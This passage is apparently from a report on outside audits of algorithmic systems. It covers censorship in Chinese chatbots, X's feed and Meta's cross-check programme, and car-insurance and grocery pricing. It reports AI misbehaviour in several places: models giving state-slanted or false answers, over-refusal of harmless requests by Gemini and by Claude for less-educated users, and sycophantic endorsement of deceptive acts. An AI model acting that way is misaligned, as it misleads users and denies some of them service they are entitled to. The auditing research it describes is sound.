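An auditor cannot tell from a refusal alone which stage produced it, but there are sometimes other clues. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests a filter applied at the time of use. The censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model seems to come from training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Naseh and colleagues found R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models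 trained on its outputs, which a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not explain. The stage matters to anyone relying on an audit because other companies build products on R1's published weights. Those products would inherit a restriction that came from training, but not one that DeepSeek applies on its own servers.

### Refusals in Chinese models

The most careful study of political refusals is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). In 2023 and 2025, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. Each question took the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model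 every question in 100 separate conversations, but managed fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that test. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

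Government rules are an obvious explanation. Another possible explanation is that the Chinese models learned from text that censors had already stripped of these subjects. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less in English. Both the Chinese and American models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models.

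Chinese developers might also have had less money or skill, or customers with different tastes. To test these explanations, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that China allows people to discuss or whose official account is well known. The subjects included Mao Zedong, the law against domestic violence and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A generally weaker or more cautious model should refuse these questions about as often as the others, but the Chinese models refused them much less often.

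This comparison is good evidence against general weakness as the explanation, but less conclusive about training data. Pan and Xu chose the 30 less sensitive subjects by judgment, then confirmed that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. Chinese websites therefore cover these subjects, and a model trained on those sites would have more training data on them. The English results weaken this objection, since dissidents and protests get plenty of coverage in English.

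Pan and Xu observed finished models and could not compare the same model built with and without the rules, so they do not claim to have proved that regulation causes the refusals. The closest case to a before-and-after test is ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also came from a university, which might explain the difference.

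American models sometimes refuse harmless political questions too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 declined political requests that showed little or no malicious intent. An auditor who finds such refusals can't assume that a government ordered them. The evidence for Pan and Xu's explanation is the pattern of refusals across subjects, languages and developers.

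### Newer models refuse less

Counting refusals now misses much of the suppression. In early 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. It gave no response on only 12 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 uncontroversial topics, but that comparison group is small. Even if R1 omitted 11% of all topics from its answers in this way, a set of 20 would show no cases about one time in ten.

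*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) audited nine newer models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. The audit covered 21,708 responses about politically sensitive subjects, mostly descriptions of photographs. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the Chinese government's account. One response judged to promote that account described tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade. The table shows results for four generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

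| Model | Released | Refused | Promoted the official account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open. Yang and colleagues also tried searching for typical refusal phrases, which caught 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the slanted answers. Slanted answers are also worse for users than refusals, because a user who is refused at least knows that something is missing.

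The trend is based on four small models that differ in size and design, so Yang and colleagues cannot say what caused it. Answers also grew about four times longer over the series, which gave a judge more text in which to find a slanted phrase. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 responses and often disagreed about slant. The AI judge missed more than half of the cases that at least two of them had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

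The audit also complicates Pan and Xu's argument about language. Every model, including the two non-Chinese ones, promoted the official account more often when asked in Chinese (16% of responses overall, against 6% in English). This effect was about as large as the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Yang and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out training data as a cause. State media text in that data could well contribute. Still, the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was 12 percentage points on the most sensitive images and only 3 on the milder ones, much as Pan and Xu would predict.

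On some safety tests, a model can score well because it is censored. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will assist political influence campaigns, so a low compliance rate normally counts as a good result. To check whether Chinese models were avoiding harm or just avoiding politics, the researchers added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Ten of the 19 models treated these much like any other political topic, and Claude Opus 5 complied with them more often than with harmless claims (83% against 70%). The researchers concluded that censorship explained part of the apparent caution in models from two Chinese developers.

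### Google's pictures of people

A restriction meant to correct bias can also create it. Image generators had tended to draw white men when users asked for a chief executive, for example. Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users found that it also drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War, and Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a post that the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing some harmless requests.

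Like the blinded college model, Gemini applied one rule to cases that differed in a way that mattered. An auditor who requested only images of doctors and chief executives would have recorded an improvement. To find the new fault, she would also have had to request images of people whose appearance is historically documented.

Developers have also overcorrected in the other direction. Ball and Hackemann describe how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its Grok chatbot to be more "politically incorrect". Grok then produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

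Suspending the feature stopped Gemini's historical errors, but it also blocked every legitimate picture of a person. Google began to restore the feature in August 2024, at first for paying users. During the six-month suspension, no outside auditor could test whether Google had fixed the fault.

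## Whether an outsider can tell that a system favours some users

Gemini's rule about pictures applied to all its users, but other systems treat some users differently. User favouritism means treating some users better because of who they are rather than what they ask or post. A platform might exempt certain accounts from its rules, or show their posts to more people. A chatbot might answer the same question worse for some people than for others. It might also agree with whatever the user seems to believe, so people who start out mistaken get worse information than people who start out right.

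Each user sees only their own treatment, so they can't tell whether the system treats others better. An outsider has to compare how it treats different users, and no method of comparison rules out every rival explanation for the results.

### Meta's protected accounts

The best-documented case of privileged accounts, Facebook's cross-check programme, came to light through a leak. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on documents about it from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Facebook's owner, Meta, then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its decisions about posts. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, explains how the programme worked.

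When software or a moderator flags an ordinary user's post as breaking the rules, Meta usually removes it or covers it with a warning. If the author was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while other staff checked it again, and it could go through up to five reviews. Any reviewer could clear it. Later reviewers could also apply exceptions, such as newsworthiness, but few ordinary posts reached that stage. A final decision took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States, and one post waited 222 days. When the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent, users viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta admitted that it would normally have disabled the account, but it only took down the content.

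Meta defended the extra reviews as a way to prevent wrongful removals. It made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. Reviewers often reversed the first decision, clearing between 30% and 90% of the flagged posts from listed accounts, depending on the period.

Meta's treatment of ordinary users' posts provides a test of this defence. From 2021 Meta also selected some of these posts for a second review, partly by estimating how likely the first decision was to be wrong. Reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they reached. But listed accounts had priority, and if nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta went ahead with the penalty. A company that only wanted to prevent mistakes would first review the posts most likely to have been wrongly flagged. Meta chose accounts for its lists partly by how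 much money a business partner spent or generated, and by how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

The Oversight Board's review of Meta's cross-check programme produced strong evidence of favouritism, but the Board had far more access than an outsider has, and even its access was limited. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions and refused to name the listed accounts, citing privacy. It also provided nothing to show that it tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate. The rate of reversals can't show whether it did, because reviewers who were afraid of offending a celebrity would also reverse many decisions.

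An outside test could hardly have found Meta's cross-check programme, because an auditor can't create a test account with a celebrity's status or see which posts Meta has flagged and left up. The figures are several years old, and Meta renamed the list-based part of cross-check in April 2024.

### Elon Musk's posts on X

When an auditor can't create a privileged account, she can look for a sudden change in how a real one performs. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) did this with Elon Musk, who owns X, formerly Twitter. They collected public counts of views, retweets and likes from January to October 2024, for Musk and for other prominent political accounts. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) explains that they first used a statistical test to find when Musk's engagement jumped. The jump coincided with 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. They then compared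 his growth after that date with that of the other accounts. The last column of the table gives the ratio.

| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The method works only if Musk's engagement would have grown in step with everyone else's without a change to the algorithm. That is doubtful because 13 July was also the day of an assassination attempt on Trump, and Musk's endorsement was news in itself. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* criticises the study for not mentioning the attempt. Musk's relative gain was largest in views, which would be expected if X had shown his posts to more people, but also if curious readers had come to look without pressing "like".

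The choice of comparison accounts also matters. In a second analysis, the researchers compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic ones. Pixel Envy points out that the Democrats were all politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr. The Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but Iyer reports no significant difference between the parties in retweets. Graham has since written that the "playing field" for attention and engagement tilted to the right after mid-July, which is a stronger claim than these mixed results support.

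One reason to take the suspicion seriously is that in 2023 Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after one by President Biden outperformed his. But Graham and Andrejevic accept that nobody outside the company can know for sure whether this happened again. Outsiders can tell from the public counts that Musk's audience grew unusually fast, but not who saw his posts or why.

### What X's published code revealed

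Unusually, X has published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed, so outsiders could in principle look for favouritism directly. Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) starts from the finished feed and traces each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code to either its source or something X had not published.

Outsiders found favouritism in X's 2023 code releases. X, formerly Twitter, had begun selling the blue checkmark, which it used to give to accounts it had verified as authentic and notable. The code multiplied the score of a paying author's post by four for viewers who followed the author and by two for viewers who did not. By the 2025 release, X had deleted some of these boosts and left others in old code that the feed no longer uses. The model that ranks posts still takes the author's paid status as an input, but X did not publish the model,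 so outsiders cannot tell whether paid status raises a post's score, lowers it or barely affects it.

Bekavac and Mayer count 13 points where an outsider can't trace the system any further in the code X released. For example, the release lists 30 weights for different kinds of engagement but sets them all to zero, because X supplies the real values when the system runs. They also found 36 references to settings in leftover 2023 code that the current feed doesn't use. An auditor who didn't check which code was in use could have reported favouritism that X had already stopped.

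X's published code could not help answer the question about Musk. Musk had said that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but X made no public updates between July 2023 and September 2025, so the published version could not have shown a change in July 2024. X published a rewritten version in January 2026, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this version omits the trained model and, "for security reasons", the engagement weights. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

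Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score the same posts twice, changing only whether the author had paid. This paired test would settle whether the system favours paying accounts, and X could run it without publishing its model.

### Invented accounts that differ in one trait

Without that help, auditors can run a paired test on the live feed by creating accounts for invented users. This is harder than it was for the housing testers, because a feed responds to everything an account has done before. If the platform shows different posts to a younger and an older invented user, the cause may be their stated ages or what each account has clicked on.

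Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to separate the two. They wrote 14 descriptions of American users, using census data and a survey of political types, and created 80 X accounts for each, 1,120 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled the accounts. It read each post along with the description and chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. Within each set of 80, all the accounts followed the same description. Twenty kept the original profile, 20 changed its location, 20 its age and 20 its gender. The effect of a trait is then

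E[*Y* | changed trait, same behaviour] − E[*Y* | original trait, same behaviour]

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average over accounts.

The accounts browsed for 24 days from the US presidential election in November 2024 and recorded over 200,000 posts. The traits made little difference when averaged over all 14 types of user. Two of 18 effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. Within types, 26 of 252 effects were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. X therefore probably responded to these traits, but in different directions for different users. With 20 accounts in each group, the study can't reliably show which users did better.

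For a finding of no difference to be evidence of equal treatment, X must also have noticed the trait. Users tell X their date of birth, but X would have to guess gender from the display name and location from the internet address. If X ignores display names, the test doesn't show how it treats women it identifies in some other way. The test also assumes X did not recognise the accounts as fake. The comparison works even if GPT-4o imitates a person imperfectly, as long as its habits affect all 80 accounts equally.

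The study found clearer differences between X's two feeds, and these remained after the same kind of correction. The "For You" feed contained 39% more toxic posts and 23% more right-leaning posts than the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. There was no significant difference in left-leaning posts. For left-leaning users, "For You" contained 80% more toxic posts, while for right-leaning users there was no significant increase.

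That tilt has possible explanations other than favouritism towards right-wing authors. Posts that provoke arguments may rank well whoever writes them. The two feeds also draw on different authors, since about half the posts in X timelines come from accounts the user doesn't follow (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*). And before Musk bought the company, Twitter's own researchers had already found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

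### Feeds donated by real users

Real users can donate data from years of ordinary use, which fake accounts lack. Diakopoulos considers this data more realistic than simulated data, and therefore harder for a company to dismiss.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 American X users in 2023, without X's cooperation. They paid participants to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They also offered extra money for installing a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed to a file, which participants could then upload. Because each uploaded file covered both feeds, the researchers could compare the same person's feed with and without the algorithm. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts by 2.9 percentage points and showed fewer posts from traditional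 news organisations.

Findings from donated data apply more widely only if the people who agree to donate resemble those who don't. Only 784 people ran the extension at the start, about 13% of those who had completed the first survey, and all of them used Chrome on a desktop computer. Researchers also cannot change a donor's age or sex, so if older donors saw more toxic posts than younger ones, the cause might be their age, the accounts they followed or the times they were online.

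Donated feeds could still have improved the study of Musk. Recordings from before and after 13 July 2024 would have shown whether his posts began to appear more often to people who did not follow him. The audit would then have measured exposure directly, although news interest would remain a possible cause of any increase.

### Chatbots that know who is asking

An auditor can test whether a chatbot favours some users by asking the same question while changing one fact about the user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI did this with names, which ChatGPT can remember from earlier conversations. They replayed real requests with different names attached and had a grading model compare the answers. They found no overall difference in quality between names associated with different genders or races, and fewer than 1% of the differences caused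 by names reflected a harmful stereotype. The grading model agreed with human raters over 90% of the time about gender stereotypes, but less often about racial ones. Outsiders can use the same method, but they don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question, they inserted a short biography of the user, varying the person's education, command of English and country. Accuracy tended to fall for users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from users described as both, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

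The two results are compatible, since a name reveals much less about a person than a biography does. But few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their schooling, so the effect in the second study may be larger than it was in practice. Developers have since replaced all these models, so neither study is good evidence about current chatbots.

Checking whether a system tends to agree with its users requires a different test, in which the auditor varies the user's stated opinion. In a similar study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed the actions users described about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when those actions involved deceiving or manipulating someone. The human respondents may have been too harsh, so the comparison does not show how much agreement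 would be right.

### When different treatment is good service

A developer can reasonably defend differences in wording, length and examples by pointing out that a good teacher also speaks differently to a child and a graduate. That argument doesn't justify Claude's refusals, because the right answer to a multiple-choice science question is the same whoever asks.

An auditor can distinguish adapting to users from favouring some of them by deciding beforehand what every user needs from an answer. Suppose a lender's customers ask its chatbot what happens if they miss a payment. A complete answer includes the late fee, the effect on the customer's credit record and the option to ask for a payment plan. If the chatbot gives customers who left school early all of this in shorter sentences, it is adapting to them. If it mentions the payment plan to 90% of graduates but 60% of early leavers, it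 is giving the second group worse service, even if its tone is friendly.

Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for such a list. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering answers higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. Users' choices are better evidence when users can see the alternatives. If early leavers saw both versions without knowing which was meant for them and preferred the shorter one, that would support the developer's defence. It would also help if users could see what the system assumed about them and switch those assumptions off.

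The same reasoning applies to platforms. Meta can justify extra review for a war reporter whose posts it often removes by mistake, because the risk of error is greater. To justify it for a large advertiser, Meta would need evidence that the advertiser's posts face a similar risk. X could argue that extra reach is part of what paying users buy, but their readers did not agree to this and may assume a high-ranking post is popular.

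### Why a test account is a poor stand-in

All the invented X accounts were new, and Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that X may weigh profile details differently for established users. A test of new accounts may exaggerate the effect of age or gender, because the platform has little information about them beyond their profiles. It may also understate the effect, because small differences may build up as each click shapes the next set of posts, and a 24-day test would miss most of that.

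The experiment with real users suggests that a feed's effect depends on the user's history with it. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, which a new account would not yet be following.

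Chatbots with personal memory create the same problem. Their answers may depend on facts stored months ago, including a user's job, illnesses and opinions, and a test account has none of these. An auditor can invent a history for the account, but she then learns only how the system treats that invented history. A real user can ask the same question with memory on and off, ideally several times because answers vary by chance. This would show whether memory changes the answer, but not which remembered fact was responsible. To identify the fact, someone would have to copy a consenting user's whole history, change one fact and ask the question again. The company can do that easily, but an outsider would usually need its help.

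## Whether the assumptions in pricing models can be audited

A company can also favour some customers by charging them less, and most customers never learn what others pay or what assumptions are behind the price. A car insurer's model starts from an expected cost, the average amount the insurer would pay in claims for similar drivers. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar. They might share only an age and a driving record, or also a postcode, a job and a credit score. The insurer then adds its expenses and a profit margin. It may also adjust the price for how likely the customer is to leave, because someone who never shops around will accept a higher price.

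Suppose Alma and Ben each have an expected claim cost of $800 a year. Alma pays $1,000 and Ben pays $1,150. The insurer expects to pay out 80% of Alma's premium in claims but only about 70% of Ben's. When insurers calculate this share from actual claims, they call it the loss ratio. A low ratio means customers get little back in claims for what they pay.

An auditor who sees only the two prices can't tell whether Ben is a worse risk or a more profitable customer. If the insurer aimed to pay out 80% of everyone's premium, a price of $1,150 would imply an expected cost of $920, and the whole gap would be due to risk. To tell risk from profit, the auditor needs the expected cost and expenses the insurer assigned to each driver, and any adjustment it made to the risk model's price.

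Even the $800 depends on the insurer's model. A version that included credit scores might put Ben's cost at $920, and part of his premium that had looked like margin would then count as expected claims cost. Claims records can test the figure, but only across many drivers. Suppose one in ten drivers like Alma or Ben makes a claim each year, and each claim costs $8,000. With 1,000 drivers of each kind, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap in loss ratios about three years in ten. With 10,000 of each, it would almost never do so.

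### Groceries, where the cost is the same

Grocery prices are easier to audit than insurance prices because a box of cereal costs the shop the same whoever buys it. If two shoppers see different prices for it at the same moment, the difference in price is a difference in the shop's margin.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Groundwork, a progressive think tank, ran it with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their online carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. The test covered three Safeway and two Target stores. Of 437 participants, 193 sent usable data.

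About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Elsewhere in the tests, every shopper saw the same bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, and those cannot all have been the usual price.

Basket totals varied by about 7%, from which the researchers estimated a possible cost of $1,200 a year for a household of four. That estimate is probably too high. The totals they list suggest that 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets at a store, so a household would pay $1,200 more only if it always got the highest prices and was compared with one that always got the lowest. Instacart told the researchers that its tests were short and assigned customers at random. If so,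 much of the difference would average out over a year.

The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who saw higher prices, and found no meaningful differences. This fits the company's account, although a small effect could easily go undetected among 193 people spread over five stores. Screenshots can't confirm Instacart's further statements that its price tests used no personal data, but that brands advertising on the platform might use behavioural data to set discounts.

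Companies also use random prices to measure how readily their customers will leave. For example, a company raises the price of eggs for some shoppers and counts how many still buy them. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its pricing algorithms help find which categories customers are more "price sensitive on". An auditor who finds random prices has therefore found the company gathering evidence for a pricing assumption, but does not learn how the company will use that evidence.

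The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025. The testers' announcement, Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), links the decision to their report, the public reaction to it and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. Publicity probably mattered, as it did after Gender Shades, but the investigation makes it hard to say how much.

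New York now requires many companies to display the label "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative objects that customers can't tell from the label which data the company used or whether the price went up or down. The requirement presumably would not have applied to Instacart's tests if they were as random as the company says. Bills in several other states would ban prices based on personal data, but by the end of 2025 the sponsors of Colorado's bill had given up on it for the session, and the sponsors of California's bill had narrowed it to grocery stores and postponed it.

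### Car insurance, where the cost is hidden

Outsiders who audit insurance prices need a substitute for the expected cost. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, published in 2017, used the average amount that all insurers in a ZIP code paid out per insured car. The reporters asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for this information, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided it. They bought price quotes for one invented customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. For each company, they compared her liability premium in mostly minority ZIP codes with her premium in other ZIP codes with similar average payouts.

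In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged her an average of over 10% more in the minority areas. In the riskier areas of Texas, 9 of 18 companies did so, as did 8 of 21 in the riskier areas of California. Liberty Mutual's gap in California was about 32%.

The insurers' main reply came from James Lynch, chief actuary of the industry-backed Insurance Information Institute. In *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), Lynch objected that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with the average loss among all drivers in her area. Suppose people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 cost $100. A 10,000-mile driver should pay $200 wherever she lives. But if all her neighbours drive 5,000 miles, her premium is twice the local average loss, and by ProPublica's reasoning the insurer is overcharging her.

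The objection is sound, but the error could go in either direction. ProPublica compared areas with equal average losses. If one area has riskier drivers, its roads must be safer, and a careful driver should pay less there. Missouri's regulator reports that insurers put 38% of drivers in a higher-risk class in ZIP codes that are over 80% minority, and 25% where the minority share is below 20%. Taken alone, that difference would make ProPublica's method understate overcharging in minority areas. Lower mileage in those areas would have the opposite effect, as would cheaper policies that pay out less, which California's data adjusted for and the other states' data did not. Without records on individual drivers, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

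ProPublica and its partner Consumer Reports replied that they had found consistent results for more than 40 driver profiles (Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017)). This does not answer Lynch's objection, because they compared every profile with the same all-driver losses. They had a better answer to another criticism, that a company's losses may differ from the state average. Nationwide had disclosed its own losses in a California filing, and when the reporters used those figures for a Nationwide subsidiary, the gap grew from 14% to 21%.

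### What loss ratios add

Regulators and insurers can compare premiums with claims for the same group of drivers. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) did this for liability cover from 2011 to 2017.

| Minority share of ZIP code | Loss ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Under 20% | 62.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 63.5% |
| 51% to 80% | 67.8% |
| Over 80% | 70.1% |

If insurers generally overcharged minority areas, the loss ratio would fall as the minority share rose. The ratio rose instead, and the department wrote that ProPublica "got the analysis entirely wrong". (One sentence in the department's report reverses the meaning of a low loss ratio, but the conclusion interprets it correctly.) Industry figures show a similar pattern. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) reports Texas ratios of 70.2% in minority neighbourhoods and 66.0% elsewhere. Illinois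 outside Chicago was the exception, with 57.2% in minority neighbourhoods and 58.5% in others, but a 10% overcharge on every policy in the minority neighbourhoods would have lowered their ratio to about 53%.

This is fairly strong evidence that insurers did not overcharge minority areas as a whole. It is much less informative about ProPublica's careful teacher, because an area's loss ratio is an average. Suppose half the drivers in an area are careful, cost $600 each and pay $900, while the rest cost $1,000 and pay $1,100. The area's loss ratio is 80%, like Alma's, but for the careful drivers it is only 67%. Missouri compared risk classes across the whole state and found similar ratios, 62.3% for lower-risk drivers and 64.6% for the others, but it did not publish that comparison for minority areas separately. Insurers also do not file with the department their rules for refusing customers,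 so it could not check who had been unable to buy a policy.

ProPublica and the Missouri regulator could therefore both be right about what they measured. To settle the matter, an auditor would need each driver's premium, risk factors and claims, which neither had.

### Allstate's two prices

Outsiders have seen an insurer's own estimate of the right price at least once. In 2013, Allstate asked Maryland to approve a new way of pricing car insurance, and it later added figures for 92,792 policies to the public filing. For each policy, the filing gave the current premium, the premium that a new risk model indicated, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, found the filing and compared the three premiums. The table shows six-month premiums for three of the customers.

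| Customer | Current price | Risk model's price | Proposed price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man aged 32, high premium | $2,617 | about $3,185 | $3,140 |
| Man aged 32, low premium | $814 | about $992 | $854 |
| Customer due a large cut | $6,150 | $1,796 | $6,144 |

The two men lived in the same county, and the risk model indicated almost the same percentage increase for both. Allstate proposed to raise the premium by 20% for the man who already paid more and by less than 5% for the other. Across Allstate's data, every customer facing an increase of 9.5% or more was already paying at least $1,883.97. The risk model indicated a cut for more than half of all customers. The median difference between what these customers paid and what the model indicated was $150, but the median proposed cut was $1.92.

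Allstate had used "retention models", which predict how likely a customer is to stay after a price change. It said it wanted to avoid extreme changes that might drive customers away. That could explain why nobody's price moved all the way at once, but not why increases could reach 20% while no cut exceeded half a percent. The Markup could not see how the retention models worked, but a simple decision tree it built from the customer data correctly predicted 99.7% of the time whether a policy would get a cut, a small increase or a large one. The amount a customer was already paying was the most important factor in who got the large increases.

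Allstate called the reporting misleading because the plan, which Maryland had rejected as unfairly discriminatory, never took effect. The company used similar algorithms in ten other states, but the reporters could not tell whether they worked the same way, because the filings in those states lacked the customer data (The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022)). In California, an actuary working for the campaign group Consumer Watchdog estimated that Allstate had overcharged customers by about $1 billion, and testified that the company knew those customers were more likely to stay. He was a witness for one side of a legal dispute, so his estimate needs independent checking.

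Outsiders could use the Maryland filing to separate risk from margin, but only if they assumed Allstate's new risk model was correct. The old and new models' estimates for some customers differed by thousands of dollars. An auditor would have had to compare both with later claims to find out which was more accurate.

### What regulators can now demand

Regulators can order an insurer to hand over figures that reporters find only by luck. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises a 2021 law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other traits. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires an insurer to keep an inventory of the models that use such data, describing each one's purpose and outputs. The insurer must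 also document its tests for racial discrimination, including the assumptions behind them. Each year an officer must sign a report of at most ten pages confirming that the company complies. These duties have covered car and health insurers as well as life insurers since October 2025.

However, Colorado has not yet adopted standards for these tests. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a 2023 draft for life insurers, had sections on estimating applicants' race and on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that in June 2026 the regulator reissued guidance excusing insurers from describing any such tests in their annual reports until it adopts standards. The regulator can still ask for the inventory and other documents, but five years after the law passed, an insurer can comply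 without reporting any measurement of how its prices differ by race.

Other states are at an earlier stage. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings state regulators together, has been piloting a way to evaluate insurers' use of AI. By September 2026 it was extending the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. In December 2026, Connecticut proposed requiring insurers to keep testing the AI they use to assess applicants and handle claims, and to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

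Regulators also need staff who can read the results. Public Citizen's *Insurance Commissioner Survey Report 2026* (2026) found that some state departments oversee thousands of insurers with only a handful of staff. Such a department may have to trust the insurer's own account of its model.

### When a predictor is accurate but unwelcome

Actuaries usually consider a price fair if it matches the customer's expected cost. US insurance law largely follows this standard, since most states forbid charging different prices to customers with similar risks. By this standard Allstate's plan was unfair, because it moved prices away from the company's own estimate of risk. By the time of The Markup's investigation, at least 18 states had issued statements against "price optimization", the practice of charging people according to their willingness to pay. Texas has since banned it, and the Consumer Federation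 of America has urged other states to do the same in *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization*.

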